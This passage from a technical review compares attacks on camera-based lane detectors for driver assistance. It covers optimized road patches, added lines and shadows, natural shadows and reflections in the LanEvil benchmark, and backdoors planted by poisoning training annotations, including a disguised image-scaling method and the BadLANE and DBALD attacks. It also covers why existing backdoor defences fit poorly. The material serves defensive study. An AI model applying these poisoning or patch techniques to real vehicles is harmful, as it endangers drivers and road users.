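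In the workshop paper, Sato and Chen also suggest that the developers of production systems chose their approaches well. Tesla's Model S used segmentation and OpenPilot used curve fitting, the two approaches that best resisted the added line, and Sato and Chen doubt that this is a coincidence. Their argument is weak because OpenPilot 0.7.0 fits curves to predicted points, whereas PolyLaneNet predicts the coefficients directly, so results for one are weak evidence about the other. The attack by Sato and colleagues also succeeded in at least 90% of cases against each of three OpenPilot lane models with different designs.

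### Attacks without access to the network

The black-box patch attack estimates the gradient by measuring the objective for many slightly different versions of the patch, then adjusts the patch towards the versions that did best. The added line is much simpler to search for, because a handful of numbers describe it, whereas a patch has thousands of pixels.

On TuSimple, the line did more damage than the black-box patch to every detector except PolyLaneNet. The closed-loop tests in the 2021 preprint point the same way. They count an attack as successful if the simulated car deviates by more than 0.735 metres from its path without the attack, in the intended direction and within 2.5 seconds. This is the share of 40 cases in which each attack succeeded:

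| Detector | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Ultra Fast | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 48% | 25% | 30% |
| LaneATT | 78% | 53% | 90% |

For LaneATT and Ultra Fast, the black-box line beat the white-box patch. Sato and Chen attribute this to a known weakness of gradient-based optimizers, which can get stuck on a mediocre solution that a broader search would avoid. However, the patch also had to look like an ordinary dirty road surface, and the line did not. The white-box and black-box patches faced the same limits, and in that comparison access to the model helped against all four detectors, by 23 to 35 points.

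The results show that keeping the network secret would not protect it, because a crude change found by trial and error misled three of the four detectors in more than half of the cases. Knowledge of the network could still help an attacker.

When Sato and Chen doubled the number of search steps for the black-box patch against PolyLaneNet, success rose only from 25% to 27.5%, which is one more case out of 40. The patch's weak results therefore probably don't come from too short a search. Sato and Chen suspect that the limits on the patch's appearance make the estimated gradients hard to use.

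### Attacks made for a different detector

An attacker without access can also build the attack on a public detector and hope it works on another, which is called transfer. Sato and Chen tried every pair of their four detectors. The next table is for white-box patches. Its success rates are higher than those above because a deviation of more than 0.735 metres to either side counts as a success.

| Patch made for | Tested on SCNN | Tested on Ultra Fast | Tested on PolyLaneNet | Tested on LaneATT |
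|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Ultra Fast | 78% | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| PolyLaneNet | 88% | 85% | 78% | 95% |
| LaneATT | 90% | 93% | 88% | 98% |

On average, a patch succeeded in 91% of cases on the detector it was made for and in 83% on the others. Sato and colleagues found less transfer between their three OpenPilot models, 63% on average. The 83% and 63% figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems and the attack objectives differ.

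The results in the PolyLaneNet column suggest that it is less robust than its reputation. Patches made for LaneATT misled it in 88% of cases, more often than patches made for PolyLaneNet itself. The gap was far wider for added lines. Lines chosen to mislead LaneATT also misled PolyLaneNet in 90% of cases, while lines chosen to mislead PolyLaneNet did so in only 48%. Effective attacks on PolyLaneNet therefore existed, but the search had failed to find them. Sato and Chen conclude that PolyLaneNet is vulnerable, but that attacks on it are harder to generate. This may be partly because the attack objective ignores PolyLaneNet's confidence scores.

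Unexpectedly, the black-box patches misled LaneATT and Ultra Fast more often when they were made for other detectors. LaneATT was misled in 88% of cases by its own patches and in 93 to 95% by patches made for the other three detectors. For Ultra Fast, the rates were 48% with its own patches and 65 to 78% with the others. (The preprint also gives 93% for Ultra Fast's own patches in one table, which the workshop paper corrects.) If a patch works better on detectors it was not designed for, its exact pattern can't matter very much. These networks were trained on TuSimple and tested on other recordings, so any unfamiliar patch on the road may have disrupted them. A harmless patch would have been a useful control here too. Counting deviations to either side also makes accidental successes more likely.

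### Newer detectors and online maps

The four detectors in these tests appeared between 2017 and 2021. As of October 2026, no one seems to have used optimized attacks to repeat the comparison on their successors. A survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, covers more than 500 papers. Its table of adversarial attacks on visual perception includes entries from 2025 and 2026, but the most recent attack on lane detection is from 2024.

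*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tests three newer networks, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. Its attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most effective candidates and needs no gradients. CLRerNet is a line-anchor detector like LaneATT, but its anchors adjust to the image, so it represents the current state of that family better than LaneATT does.

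*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes CLRNet in a benchmark built on the driving simulator CARLA and applies the one-step gradient attack and its repeated version to the camera images. In their standard form, both attacks change pixels all over the image to raise the training loss. Such a test shows whether predictions get worse, but not whether an attacker could push the car to a chosen side. It also assumes that the attacker can alter the camera feed, a much stronger assumption than being able to alter the road.

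*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found OpenPilot highly susceptible to patches aimed at its lane centering and adaptive cruise control.

Other recent work attacks online map construction, a task closely related to lane detection, in which a network uses the car's sensors to draw a local map of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings directly in road coordinates. MapTR, one of the best-known models, represents each of these elements as a set of points. Because the output is again geometry, an attack has to change shapes. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents two attacks, "Road Straightening" and "Early Turn", named after the changes they aim to cause. It measures the map's accuracy and how often the planned route becomes unsafe or can no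 longer reach its goal. It also tests whether attacks optimized on MapTR work on another model, VectorMapNet, and includes models that combine cameras with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses an image-generating network to search for attacks on the same kind of model.

These models have information that SCNN and LaneATT lack. According to *TwinIR* (2026), many of them use the pairing of left and right boundaries, other geometric relations or earlier frames, and can reconstruct a corrupted element from what remains. Its attack therefore acts on two points in coordination. By the same reasoning, a lane detector with memory should be harder to mislead than the single-frame detectors that Sato and Chen tested. However, OpenPilot 0.7.0 carried information from one frame to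 the next, and the path-bending attack still worked by misleading it over many frames in a row.

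## Shadows, road repairs and other natural causes of false lanes

Lane detectors also make mistakes on roads that nobody has tampered with. A filter for thin, bright stripes responds to paint and also to a strip of sunlight between two shadows or a seam of wet tar that reflects the sky. In a road trial of about 1,200 kilometres, iMOVE Australia (2020) found that cameras had trouble with cracked pavement, water and ghost lines, which are traces of old markings. According to Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, the contrast between a marking and the road surface is critical for camera-based lane detection.

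Such trials show which road features cause errors but not how large their effect is, because there is no image of the same road without the crack or puddle. CULane's shadow category has the same limitation. A simulator can avoid it by producing the same scene with and without the feature.

### The LanEvil benchmark

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, built such scenes in the CARLA simulator. Each scene has a clean version and one or more versions with an ordinary but misleading sight, which they call an environmental illusion. There are 14 kinds in four groups:

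- **Road damage:** cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails
- **Traffic obstruction:** pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles
- **Shadow:** shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires
- **Reflection:** reflected sunlight, streetlight and light from other vehicles

The sunlit gaps in a railing's shadow can match painted lines in shape and colour, so a detector may mistake them for lanes. Traffic and glare mostly hide real markings instead of creating false ones.

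The benchmark has 94 scenes and 90,292 images. The detectors train on 40,000 clean images. Of the 50,292 test images, 14,251 are clean and 36,041 contain an illusion.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* presents the July 2026 extension, LanEvil++. It keeps the same images, adds two detectors and tests vision-language models. Its results for the original five detectors are identical to those from 2024, so they aren't an independent replication.

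### How much the scores fall

Illusions lower accuracy by an average of 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49 points across seven detectors. LaneATT's accuracy, for example, falls by 5.32 points, from 78.85% to 73.53%. The 2024 averages over five detectors were almost the same, at 5.37 and 10.70 points.

Averaging the seven detectors' results for each group gives these falls in points:

| Group | Fall in accuracy | Fall in F1 |
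|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |

Shadows reduce accuracy the most and reflections reduce F1 the most, though the two are close on both measures. The 7.20-point loss from shadows is an average, although the abstract of the 2026 paper describes it as a maximum. GANet loses 9.58 points to shadows and 10.02 to reflections.

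F1 falls about twice as far as accuracy, partly because it uses a cut-off. If a boundary has 35 correct rows out of 40 and an illusion makes two of them wrong, its accuracy drops by only 5 points, but that puts it below the cut-off, so it no longer counts as found. Unlike accuracy, F1 also penalizes false boundaries. Neither score separates false boundaries from missed ones.

The averages also depend on the mix of mild and severe images. Accuracy falls by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94 at the mildest of five severity levels, and by 19.07 and 33.89 at the most severe. Even if the three middle levels were no worse than the mildest, an equal mix of all five would lower accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. The reported average fall is smaller, so the most severe images probably make up a small part of the test set.

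### Results by detector family

The next table gives the results by detector. SCNN uses its own standard encoder, and the others use ResNet-18. The paper classifies LaneFormer, a 2022 detector, as anchor-based.

| Detector | Family | Clean accuracy | Fall | Clean F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | segmentation | 69.36% | 4.05 | 49.19 | 11.49 |
| Ultra Fast | row anchors | 69.90% | 4.44 | 31.65 | 8.08 |
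| BézierLaneNet | curve fitting | 75.52% | 5.52 | 47.95 | 8.46 |
| GANet | keypoints | 88.08% | 7.53 | 83.25 | 14.61 |
| LaneATT | line anchors | 78.85% | 5.32 | 53.80 | 10.85 |
| CLRNet | line anchors | 88.21% | 4.72 | 83.40 | 9.51 |
| LaneFormer | anchors | 89.98% | 5.29 | 86.11 | 10.43 |

GANet loses the most points in both accuracy and F1, but its clean scores were also higher than most. As a share of clean F1, Ultra Fast loses the most, at 26%, compared with 18% for GANet and 11% for CLRNet. SCNN has the smallest fall in accuracy but the second-largest fall in F1, so it is hard to call robust.

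The results don't show that any one detector family resists illusions best. LaneATT and CLRNet both use line anchors, yet their clean F1 scores differ by almost 30 points. CLRNet's F1 score with illusions, 73.89, is far higher than LaneATT's without them.

Small differences in the table may also come from how the overall figures were averaged. The figures for CLRNet and LaneFormer are plain averages of the four groups. The figures for the other five seem to give more weight to groups with more images, and nearly half of the altered images show reflections. With a plain average, LaneATT's accuracy would fall by 4.82 points, about the same as CLRNet's.

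### Closed-loop runs with OpenPilot and model cars

Zhang and colleagues also connected OpenPilot to CARLA. They chose eight scenes, two from each group, and ran each five times with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a failure when the car's lateral deviation exceeded 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. They did not specify whether they measured the deviation from the lane centre or from the path without the illusion. OpenPilot failed by this standard in 92.31% of frames in the road-damage scenes, and the car hit a wall in a scene with tyre marks.

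The 92.31% is hard to interpret because there is no matching figure for the clean scenes. The limit is also low. In the closed-loop tests by Sato and Chen, the simulated car strayed 0.18 to 0.21 metres from the lane centre within one second even without an attack, so some of OpenPilot's failures may be ordinary drift. Road damage also had the smallest effect on the detectors' scores, so either those scores predict driving performance poorly or something else in these scenes affected OpenPilot.

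Baidu's driving system Apollo stopped in six of eight similar tests, and Zhang and colleagues counted the stops as failures. Stopping for a false line is also a mistake, but how dangerous it is depends on the traffic behind the car.

LanEvil++ also tested LaneATT on a small model car driving on a tabletop road. The car completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with shadows or a damaged surface. The runs without illusions provide a proper control, but the steering was crude. Every half second, the car went left, right or straight on, depending on which part of the image contained the lane centre. A slight shift of the predicted lane could therefore change the command completely, whereas OpenPilot's controller would have turned the wheel only slightly.

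### Real roads and the limits of simulated images

Zhang and colleagues filmed highways and city roads in varied weather and selected 1,400 images covering all 14 kinds of illusion. A LaneATT model trained on TuSimple was less accurate on these images than on normal frames, by 7.48 points for road damage, 8.61 for traffic obstruction, 13.55 for shadows and 12.84 for reflections.

These drops are roughly two to three times as large as LaneATT's in the simulator. Real illusions may be worse, but the researchers picked the images by hand and may have favoured striking cases. Wet city streets were also unfamiliar to a detector trained on TuSimple, which could have hurt its performance even without an illusion. The normal frames may not fully correct for this, because they don't show the same moment with only the shadow removed.

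The researchers also report that a real car using driver assistance steered noticeably off course in shadows. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from giving details, so the report is little more than an anecdote.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* tests how well simulated images can replace real ones by training LaneATT on simulated images alone. The model reached an F1 of 91.56 on TuSimple and 69.32 on CULane, compared with 96.77 and 76.68 after training on those datasets. The paper describes the gap as 2–5%, but these scores differ by 5.2 and 7.4 points. The gap shrinks to less than 3 points only after further training on 100 real images.

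The gap is much larger in the other direction. LaneATT trained on TuSimple scored 48.34 on the LanEvil test images, and further training on clean simulated images raised this to 62.92. Much of the initial weakness therefore came from the simulator's unfamiliar look and not from the illusions.

The *CARLANE* benchmark (2022) tested methods for transferring lane detectors from simulated to real images. The transferred detectors reported many more false lanes and missed many more real ones than detectors trained on annotated images of the target roads.

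A hundred volunteers rated the LanEvil images almost as natural as real photographs (3.89 against 3.98 out of 5), but a network may respond to differences in texture that people don't notice. The finding that shadows and reflections do more harm than road damage is fairly credible, because it also holds for the real images. The exact size of the drops in performance is much less certain.

### Vision-language driving models

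A vision-language driving model takes camera images and text, and answers questions about the scene or issues driving commands. LanEvil++ tests four such models on 1,596 short video clips with 41,855 question-and-answer pairs, though one passage of the paper gives the number of pairs as 48,155. The questions cover the scene, the objects in it, the lanes, how other road users move and what the car should do. GPT-4o drafted the pairs, and people checked them.

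The main measure is the GPT score, ChatGPT's rating of how closely an answer matches the expected meaning. Illusions lower it by 2.03 points on average. A second score, for wording, falls by 0.75 points. Traffic obstruction lowers the GPT score most, by 3.26 points according to the table (3.51 in the text), while shadows lower it by only 0.56.

These smaller falls don't mean that the models detect lanes better than conventional detectors. Many questions don't concern lane position, and an answer such as "keep to the current lane" can be right even if the model has misplaced both boundaries. GPT scores also can't be converted to pixels or centimetres. The paper also states that the models received further training on LanEvil++, although it describes the part for these models as test data only. If they trained on some of the test clips, their scores would be too high.

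Illusions made closed-loop driving much worse. LMDrive, a vision-language model that drives a simulated car, exceeded the 0.285-metre limit in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without them. A second model car, controlled by vision-language models, completed 4 of 40 tabletop runs with illusions and 23 of 40 without them.

### Training on misleading patches

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called Attention Area Mixing. It starts with images on which the detector does worse than average. In each image, it finds the areas that most influenced the prediction and cuts out those that don't overlap with a real lane. It then pastes these areas into other training images without changing the lane annotations, so the detector learns that they are not lanes.

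The 2024 version raised accuracy under illusions by 3.76% on average in tests with LaneATT and Ultra Fast. The 2026 version, which also uses areas that the detector had largely ignored, raised accuracy by 4.23%. Other ways of varying the training images raised it by less than 1.5%. Training on adversarial perturbations, a common defence against attacks, lowered accuracy by 1.45%.

If the 4.23% means percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, the method recovers most of the 4.9 points that the two detectors lost on average. But another table in the paper lists an accuracy of up to 89.78% for LaneATT with this method, about 11 points above its score on clean images in the main test. A gain of 4.23 points can't explain that difference, so the two tables must use different encoders or test images.

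For vision-language models, the 2026 paper adds an optimized instruction before each question. Combined with the image method, this instruction raised the GPT score by 3.82%, more than illusions had lowered it for the two models tested. Part of the gain must therefore come from better answers in general rather than resistance to illusions.

### Natural illusions compared with optimized attacks

Optimized attacks usually reduce accuracy more than natural illusions do. SCNN, Ultra Fast and LaneATT lost 31 to 51 points of accuracy in white-box tests by Sato and Chen, but 4 to 5.3 points when tested on LanEvil's simulated illusions. However, the LanEvil detectors were trained on simulated images and had much lower scores even before the illusions were introduced.

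The real-road images allow a closer comparison, because both studies used a LaneATT with a ResNet-34 encoder trained on TuSimple. The black-box results are from Sato and Chen's 2021 preprint.

| Change to the scene | Test images | Fall in LaneATT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box patch | TuSimple | 7 points |
| Natural road damage | LanEvil, real roads | 7.5 points |
| Natural shadows | LanEvil, real roads | 13.6 points |
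| Black-box line | TuSimple | 16 points |
| White-box patch | TuSimple | 43 points |

Natural shadows lowered accuracy more than a patch optimized without access to the network, and nearly as much as an added line. Only the white-box attack had a clearly larger effect. The comparison is rough, since the attack tests used only 30 highway clips and scored only the ego lane's boundaries. Accuracy also doesn't measure the direction of an error, and a shadow, unlike an attack on the steering, may just as well hide one boundary or shift the two in opposite directions.

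The LanEvil scores also don't measure how often a driver would encounter such illusions. A 13.6-point drop matters more if it happens every sunny afternoon than if it happens only with an unusual railing and a low sun.

An attacker can also create misleading shadows deliberately. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* uses shadows whose sunlit gaps resemble lane markings, much like LanEvil's railing shadows. The attacker doesn't need to touch the road or know the specific network. In simulated drives with OpenPilot, the car committed the intended violation in up to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. In a separate study, 83.6% of participants viewing simulated driving scenes didn't notice the pattern, so a supervising driver might have little warning before the car began to turn.

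## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An attacker plants a backdoor in a lane detector by pairing wrong annotations with training images that all contain the same trigger. The network can then learn to follow the painted lane markings normally but place the lane elsewhere when the trigger is in view.

### Who could poison lane data

Developers of self-driving software often pay outside firms to annotate their images. Han and colleagues therefore consider the most likely attacker to be a dishonest data vendor or annotation service. They add that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has warned of this threat to autonomous driving.

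Attackers could also plant backdoors through shared datasets, since a developer who downloads a copy of TuSimple or CULane has to trust whoever hosts it. The evidence for such attacks so far comes only from experiments in which researchers poisoned the data themselves.

### Wrong curves as targets

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, define four ways to falsify an annotation. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of LanEvil.) If boundary l_i consists of the points p₁ to p_m, the attacker can replace it as follows:

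- **Removal:** l_i′ = ∅, so the annotation contains no boundary at all.
- **Shift:** p_j′ = p_j + (β, 0), which moves every point sideways by β pixels.
- **Rotation:** the boundary turns by a fixed angle about its first point.
- **Straightening:** the first few points stay where they are, and the others move onto a straight line through them.

Removing the detected lane leaves the controller with no lane to follow. Straightening it would send a car straight on where the road bends, and the other two changes would steer the car to one side.

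Zhang and colleagues use a shift of 60 pixels. In the earlier example of a 3.6-metre lane, moving both boundaries by that much shifts the lane on the road by 24 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres and by 2.4 metres at 50 metres. This is equivalent to rotating the lane almost 3° about the camera.

### Two ways to poison TuSimple

Han and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on lane detection in 2022. They poisoned TuSimple's 3,626 training images in two ways.

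In the first, each poisoned image contains the trigger and has a wrong annotation, in which the lane veers to one side. Anyone who overlaid the annotated curve on the image would notice the mistake.

The second way hides the manipulation. Before training, software shrinks each image to the size the network expects, and changes too slight to notice at full size can dominate the shrunken version. A poisoned image can therefore show an ordinary right-hand bend at full size, with a correct annotation and no trigger, but a left-hand bend with the trigger after shrinking. The annotation still describes a right-hand bend, so the network learns to report one when the trigger appears on a road that bends left.

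### Rotation angle

Han and colleagues measure the damage by the rotation angle, which is the angle between the travel direction implied by the true lane and that implied by the predicted lane. Let P_s be the car's current position, P_g the midpoint between the far ends of the two true boundaries, and P_t the same midpoint for the predicted ones. If u is the vector from P_s to P_g and v the vector from P_s to P_t, then

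α = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ).

If the far end of a straight lane lies 390 pixels above the car's position in the image, and the detector places that end 142 pixels too far left, then u = (0, 390), v = (−142, 390) and α = 20°.

Han and colleagues appear to measure this angle in the image, where perspective enlarges it. With the camera from the earlier example, a shift of 142 pixels at the lane's far end corresponds to 5.7 metres on the road, 50 metres ahead. Seen from above, the lane's direction has changed by only about 7°, so a rotation angle of 20° doesn't mean that the car turns by 20°. The change would still take the car well out of its lane.

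The formula also uses only the far ends of the boundaries and ignores whether the error is to the left or right, so two predictions with the same angle can make the car drive quite differently.

### Results on four detectors

For the attack with wrong annotations, Han and colleagues poisoned 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 images and trained four detectors on each version of the data. They tested every detector on 50 clean images and on the same 50 images with the trigger added. The table gives average rotation angles.

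| Detector | Backdoored, no trigger | Not backdoored, trigger | 20 poisoned images, trigger | 100 poisoned images, trigger | Average of all five backdoored versions, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.6° | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 25.7° |
| Ultra Fast | 0.5° | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 24.0° |

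The third column is a control, which the optimized patch attacks lacked. The trigger hardly affects a detector trained on clean data, so the large angles come from the poisoning rather than from an unfamiliar object on the road.

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, produce over 90% of the angle that 100 produce with SCNN, LaneATT and PolyLaneNet, and about three quarters of it with Ultra Fast. On clean images, the angle stayed between 0.5° and 2.8° for every backdoored detector, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

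With test sets of only 50 images, small differences mean little. LaneATT's angle fell from 26.3° with 80 poisoned images to 25.4° with 100, probably by chance. Ultra Fast's result is more consistent, since it had the lowest angle at every poisoning level.

But Ultra Fast did not resist the disguised attack any better than the other detectors. Han and colleagues selected 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends for that attack. When the planted rule turned left-hand bends into right-hand ones, the average angle was 30.3° for Ultra Fast, 26.8° for SCNN and about 21° for the other two. In the opposite direction, it was 34.9° for SCNN and between 21° and 24° for the rest. These larger angles don't show that the disguised attack is stronger, because reversing a bend requires a bigger change than redirecting a lane to one side.

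In their introduction, Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but this figure does not appear in any of their results tables. In the appendix, they calculate a success rate from lane accuracy and find it very low for every detector. They reject this measure because it covers all the boundaries in an image, whereas their attack affects only the ego lane. The rotation angles are better evidence of the attack's effect than either success rate.

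### Two test vehicles

Han and colleagues also tested backdoored detectors on two vehicles, an Apollo D-Kit from Baidu and an unmanned ground vehicle from Weston Robot, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the ground vehicle's detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees.

This shows that a planted rule learned from edited images can also work with a real camera and change how a real vehicle moves. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Han and colleagues present the runs as pictures and videos without saying how many they made or how many failed.

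### BadLANE and changing conditions

The trigger used by Han and colleagues works only in a particular arrangement, chosen so that normal traffic would not set off the backdoor. But a moving car's camera records an object from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, BadLANE, for these conditions. Its trigger can take many forms that look like ordinary dirt, and its poisoned images cover different kinds of weather and light.

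They define success as the share of points in the falsified annotation that the detector reproduces to within 20 pixels. They poisoned 10% of TuSimple, about 360 images, and varied the trigger's position, shape, size and viewing angle, as well as sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. The table gives the average success as a percentage, with the result for the attack by Han and colleagues in brackets.

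| Planted change | LaneATT | Ultra Fast, second version | PolyLaneNet | RESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 96.9 (39.7) | 91.4 (41.0) | 93.2 (34.4) | 96.8 (46.8) |
| Shift | 92.8 (70.5) | 91.7 (70.9) | 83.4 (67.3) | 95.2 (72.4) |
| Rotation | 91.1 (77.4) | 92.5 (78.8) | 67.4 (66.1) | 94.8 (83.6) |
| Straightening | 93.3 (93.2) | 94.6 (93.8) | 87.0 (87.3) | 94.7 (94.5) |

The older attack works much less well outside its original setting. When used to shift lanes on LaneATT, it scored 94.2% in that setting, but 55.3% when the trigger moved and 51.4% in bright sunlight. BadLANE scored 86.5% and 92.0% under the same two changes.

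Most of these percentages overstate success, because a failed attack doesn't score zero. An older attack that failed to implant a backdoor in PolyLaneNet still scores about 53% for shifted lanes in all conditions, so the 51.4% in sunlight means that the attack failed completely. The measure probably also counts image rows in which neither the prediction nor the falsified annotation has a lane point.

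The results for straightening are almost uninformative because TuSimple's roads are mostly straight. A straightened annotation is nearly the same as the real one, so even a failed attack scores over 90% on three of the detectors. Zhang and colleagues still include straightening in the average gain of 25.15 points they claim over earlier attacks. The gain was 61.16 points for removal, 24.47 for shifts, 14.53 for rotation and 0.45 for straightening.

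PolyLaneNet resisted rotation best. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rotated boundaries need more complex polynomials than it can easily learn.

Poisoning only 1% of the training images was enough to plant a lane-shifting backdoor, with success rates from 66.8% for PolyLaneNet to 88.2% for RESA. Poisoning 10% was more reliable.

If a trigger works in many forms, real dirt could activate the backdoor by accident and expose it during road tests. BadLANE lowered accuracy on clean images by no more than about two points, but TuSimple's images show highways in fair weather, so they are a poor test of how often dirt would activate the backdoor.

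### A robot car on an indoor track

Zhang and colleagues also tested a backdoored LaneATT on a JetBot, a small robot car, which drove at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane, which happened in 4 of 60 runs with a clean track and lens, 55 of 60 with a trigger on the track, and 49 of 60 with dirt on the lens.

These are the only closed-loop backdoor results for lane detection with proper trial counts. However, there was no comparison run using an unpoisoned LaneATT with the same marks and dirty lens, which might have confused that model too. A robot with a simple steering program on a toy track also differs greatly from a car on a road.

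### DBALD and its three planted changes

Liao and colleagues designed DBALD (published in 2025, revised in 2026) to make poisoned images harder to spot. An image-generating model draws the trigger into each training image so that it blends in with the scene. The attacker uses the gradients of a lane detector to find where the network will learn the trigger most easily.

Liao and colleagues tested removal, a shift of 60 pixels and a rotation of 9°, again with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives success rates in per cent. They report no rotation results for TuSimple.

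| Detector | CULane, removal | CULane, rotation | CULane, shift | TuSimple, removal | TuSimple, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 81.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| ADNet | 66.5 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| SCNN | 76.2 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 95.8 | 91.3 |
| RESA | 78.2 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 96.6 | 94.3 |

Attack success rates are lower on CULane partly because the detectors are less accurate there. The backdoored LaneATT finds 74.2% of lane points on clean CULane images and reproduces the same share of the shifted points when the trigger is present. ADNet is the exception, since its clean accuracy is 82.4% but the attack succeeds in only 66.5% of cases on average. LaneATT and ADNet both use line anchors, so their detector family doesn't explain the difference.

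Liao and colleagues report an average gain of 10.87% over the state of the art, which matches DBALD's lead over BadLANE on CULane in percentage points. However, the older attack by Han and colleagues did better than BadLANE on that dataset, and DBALD beats it by only 6.2 points. On TuSimple, DBALD beats BadLANE by 6.4 points, and about two thirds of that gain comes from ADNet.

As with BadLANE, the attack works with fewer poisoned images than the main tests used. With 1% of the training images poisoned, a planted shift on CULane reached 64.3% for LaneATT and 68.2% for RESA. Liao and colleagues give this 1% as 177 images, but 1% of CULane's full training set is 889, so they may have trained on only part of it.

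The researchers tested the attack outside the datasets, using 100 photographs they took of a trigger on four closed roads. The planted shift succeeded in 57% of these, and in 62% of 50 photographs of another trigger. Simulated rain, blur or occlusion lowered the first trigger's success rate to between 45% and 49%.

It is unclear whether these percentages count photographs or lane points. If they count points, 57% is weak evidence, because the least effective older attacks scored about 47% for the same planted shift on CULane. The test also didn't involve driving a vehicle, so it doesn't show how the predictions would have affected steering.

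### What each attacker has to know

The poisoning attack by Han and colleagues requires the least knowledge. The attacker can add a few training images but doesn't control the training or know which detector the developer will use. The same poisoned data misled all four detectors. The disguised version also requires knowing how the developer's software shrinks images, but this is a small obstacle because 20 of the 21 open-source detectors the researchers examined use one of two common methods.

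Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker has access only to the training data. But BadLANE prepares its triggers using a network of the same type as the target, trained on clean data, so the attacker must at least guess the type. The attack still works without this preparation, but its average success rate against LaneATT in changing light and weather falls from 93.1% to 83.1%.

In DBALD, the attacker knows both the dataset and the detector that the victim will deploy. Liao and colleagues tested how much knowing the detector matters, using a backdoor that shifts the lanes RESA detects. The attack succeeded 76.9% of the time when they prepared the poisoned images with RESA, 71.5% with LaneATT and 69.4% with no detector. Knowing the detector therefore raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, so keeping the model secret would prevent little of the damage.

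### Checking the training data

Liao and colleagues tested whether three detectors of manipulated or computer-generated images could pick out the poisoned images. Each detector classified more than 90% of clean images correctly. The most successful one flagged 59.3% of BadLANE's images on CULane but only 2.7% of DBALD's. The claimed 56.59% improvement in stealth is the difference between these two rates. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, flagged 3% or 6% of DBALD's images as anomalous, depending on the trigger.

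All of these checks examined the image and ignored the annotation. DBALD's triggers may blend in, but its annotated curves still run 60 pixels beside the paint or are missing. If 10% of a dataset were poisoned, a person who overlaid the annotations on 50 randomly chosen images would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. If Han and colleagues' 20 images were among 3,626, a random sample of 100 would have about a 43% chance of including at least one. Their disguised images would pass this inspection unless the inspector viewed them after they had been shrunk.

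### Why Neural Cleanse and STRIP do not apply directly

Neural Cleanse, a well-known test for backdoors, examines the trained model without access to the poisoned data. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), for each class it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign images from all other classes to that class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to its target class, so the change needed for that class is unusually small.

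A lane detector has no list of classes for Neural Cleanse to go through. Its existence score distinguishes "boundary" from "no boundary", but two classes are too few for the method's anomaly index. This index is the distance of a class's value from the median, divided by 1.482 times the median of all such distances. Two values are always equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.482, or about 0.67. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out that this is far below the alarm threshold of 2, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

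STRIP tests individual images while the model is in use. It blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and checks whether the predicted class changes. If the class hardly varies, a trigger is probably controlling the output. Blending road images would mix the lane markings of different scenes, and a lane detector doesn't assign the image a single class whose stability could be measured.

Researchers have adapted Neural Cleanse to models that output numbers. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) treats the attacker's target output y as another unknown:

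minimize (1/N) Σ ℓ(y, f(A(x_i, m, Δ))) + λ|m| over m, Δ and y.

Here A adds a candidate trigger to image x_i, where m describes the area the trigger covers and Δ describes its appearance. The loss ℓ measures how far the output f is from y, and λ sets the penalty for large triggers. The tests covered gaze direction and head pose, not lane detection.

The formula is meant to find a trigger that gives every image the same output. This includes a trigger that removes lanes, because the output is always empty, but not one that shifts them, because the shifted lane still depends on where the real one is. A version for lane detectors would have to search for a trigger that causes the same change in every output. Liao and colleagues know of no backdoor detector made specifically for lane detection.

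### Pruning, fine-tuning and filtering

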